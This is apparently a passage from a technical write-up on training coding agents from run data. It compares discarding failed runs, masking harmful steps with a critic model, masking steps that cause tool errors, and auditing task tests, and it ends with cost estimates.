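Discarding the failed runs improved the score by 2.4 points over training on everything, and keeping the good steps from those runs improved it by 3.7. The 1.3-point difference between the two methods has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3. But two models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, so the difference is less certain than the interval suggests. Pass@7 didn't change, which suggests that keeping the good steps made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

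A second experiment supports the masking itself. Slinko and colleagues trained three models without masking and two with it, using only the 5,000 failed runs. The models trained with masking averaged 29.7%, and those trained without it averaged 28.5%.

### The critic's errors

Slinko and colleagues labeled 444 steps by hand and found that the critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, flagged only 28% of the harmful ones. Of the steps it flagged, 60% were harmful.

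Suppose 24 of every 100 steps in failed runs are wrong, the upper end of the range found by hand. A critic with these error rates would mark about 11 steps, 7 wrong and 4 fine. Training would then use the other 89 steps, of which 17 are wrong, so the share of wrong steps falls only from 24% to 19%. Losing 4 good steps does little harm when there are thousands of runs. The wrong steps that the critic misses do more harm, because the model learns to imitate them.

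The score fell from 32.2% to 29.4% when the same critic also masked the passing runs. Passing runs contain fewer wrong steps, so a larger share of the critic's marks there are probably mistakes. The critic's instructions may have made this worse. It was instructed to imagine the shortest path to a fix and mark steps that deviate from it as harmful, which could include opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant. But an agent that doesn't know the answer has to explore, and a passing run is good evidence that its exploration worked.

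Newer or specially trained critics may do better. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to tell successful runs from failed ones, which raised its accuracy from 57% to 78%. But judging a whole run is a different task from finding its incorrect steps, and failed runs often have several. The training data for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) has 737 incorrect steps in 259 failed software runs, or almost three per run.

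Some wrong steps can be found without a critic. Tao and colleagues searched the command outputs for error messages and masked the steps that caused them, such as a request for lines beyond the end of a file. They did not mask steps whose errors came from reproducing a bug or running tests, since a good agent causes those errors on purpose. This raised the score of their 8-billion-parameter model by 2.0 points and that of their 32-billion-parameter model by 2.2. *Let It Flow* (2025) also sets the loss to zero for steps that cause tool errors. In the example above, this method would miss both wrong steps, because neither produces an error message.

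### When filtering whole runs is enough

With a strong teacher, training on passing runs instead of failed ones makes only a small difference. Slinko and colleagues' models scored 30.9% after training on 5,000 passing runs and 28.5% after training on 5,000 failed ones. The untrained model scored 7.0%, so most of what the student learned, such as how to search a repository and use the tools, was also present in the failed runs.

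*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no tests. A teacher model changes some existing code and describes the change, then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. Each run's score is the share of the original change's lines that it reproduces. In experiments with up to 7,400 runs, models trained on high-scoring runs did no better than models trained on unfiltered ones. This is only weak evidence against filtering by tests, because a correct patch can share few lines with the original. The final 32-billion-parameter agent reached 54.2%. Shen and colleagues also note that a student rarely exceeds its teacher by much, so developers without a stronger teacher may need reinforcement learning.

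Better tests can help about as much as masking. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 512 audited SWE-Gym tasks. The model scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than when trained on the same number of original tasks of matched difficulty. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved, without checking their tests, gave no such gain. The benefit is probably smaller for a filtered dataset, because false fails do less harm there than under GRPO.

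A filter on whole runs is therefore a reasonable choice when passing runs are plentiful and come from a strong model. Masking steps that cause tool errors costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing from the start. Failed runs are more valuable when the tasks are hard and few runs pass. Tao and colleagues gained 1.2 points by adding about 4,000 failed runs that had found every file needing a change, a condition that a script can check against the reference fix. Using a critic is more expensive. Slinko and colleagues spent $660 on 5,000 failed runs, or about 13 cents each. Shen and colleagues estimate that generating a new SWE-smith run costs about 52 cents, so even a mediocre critic can be a cheap way to get more from runs that a developer has already paid for.
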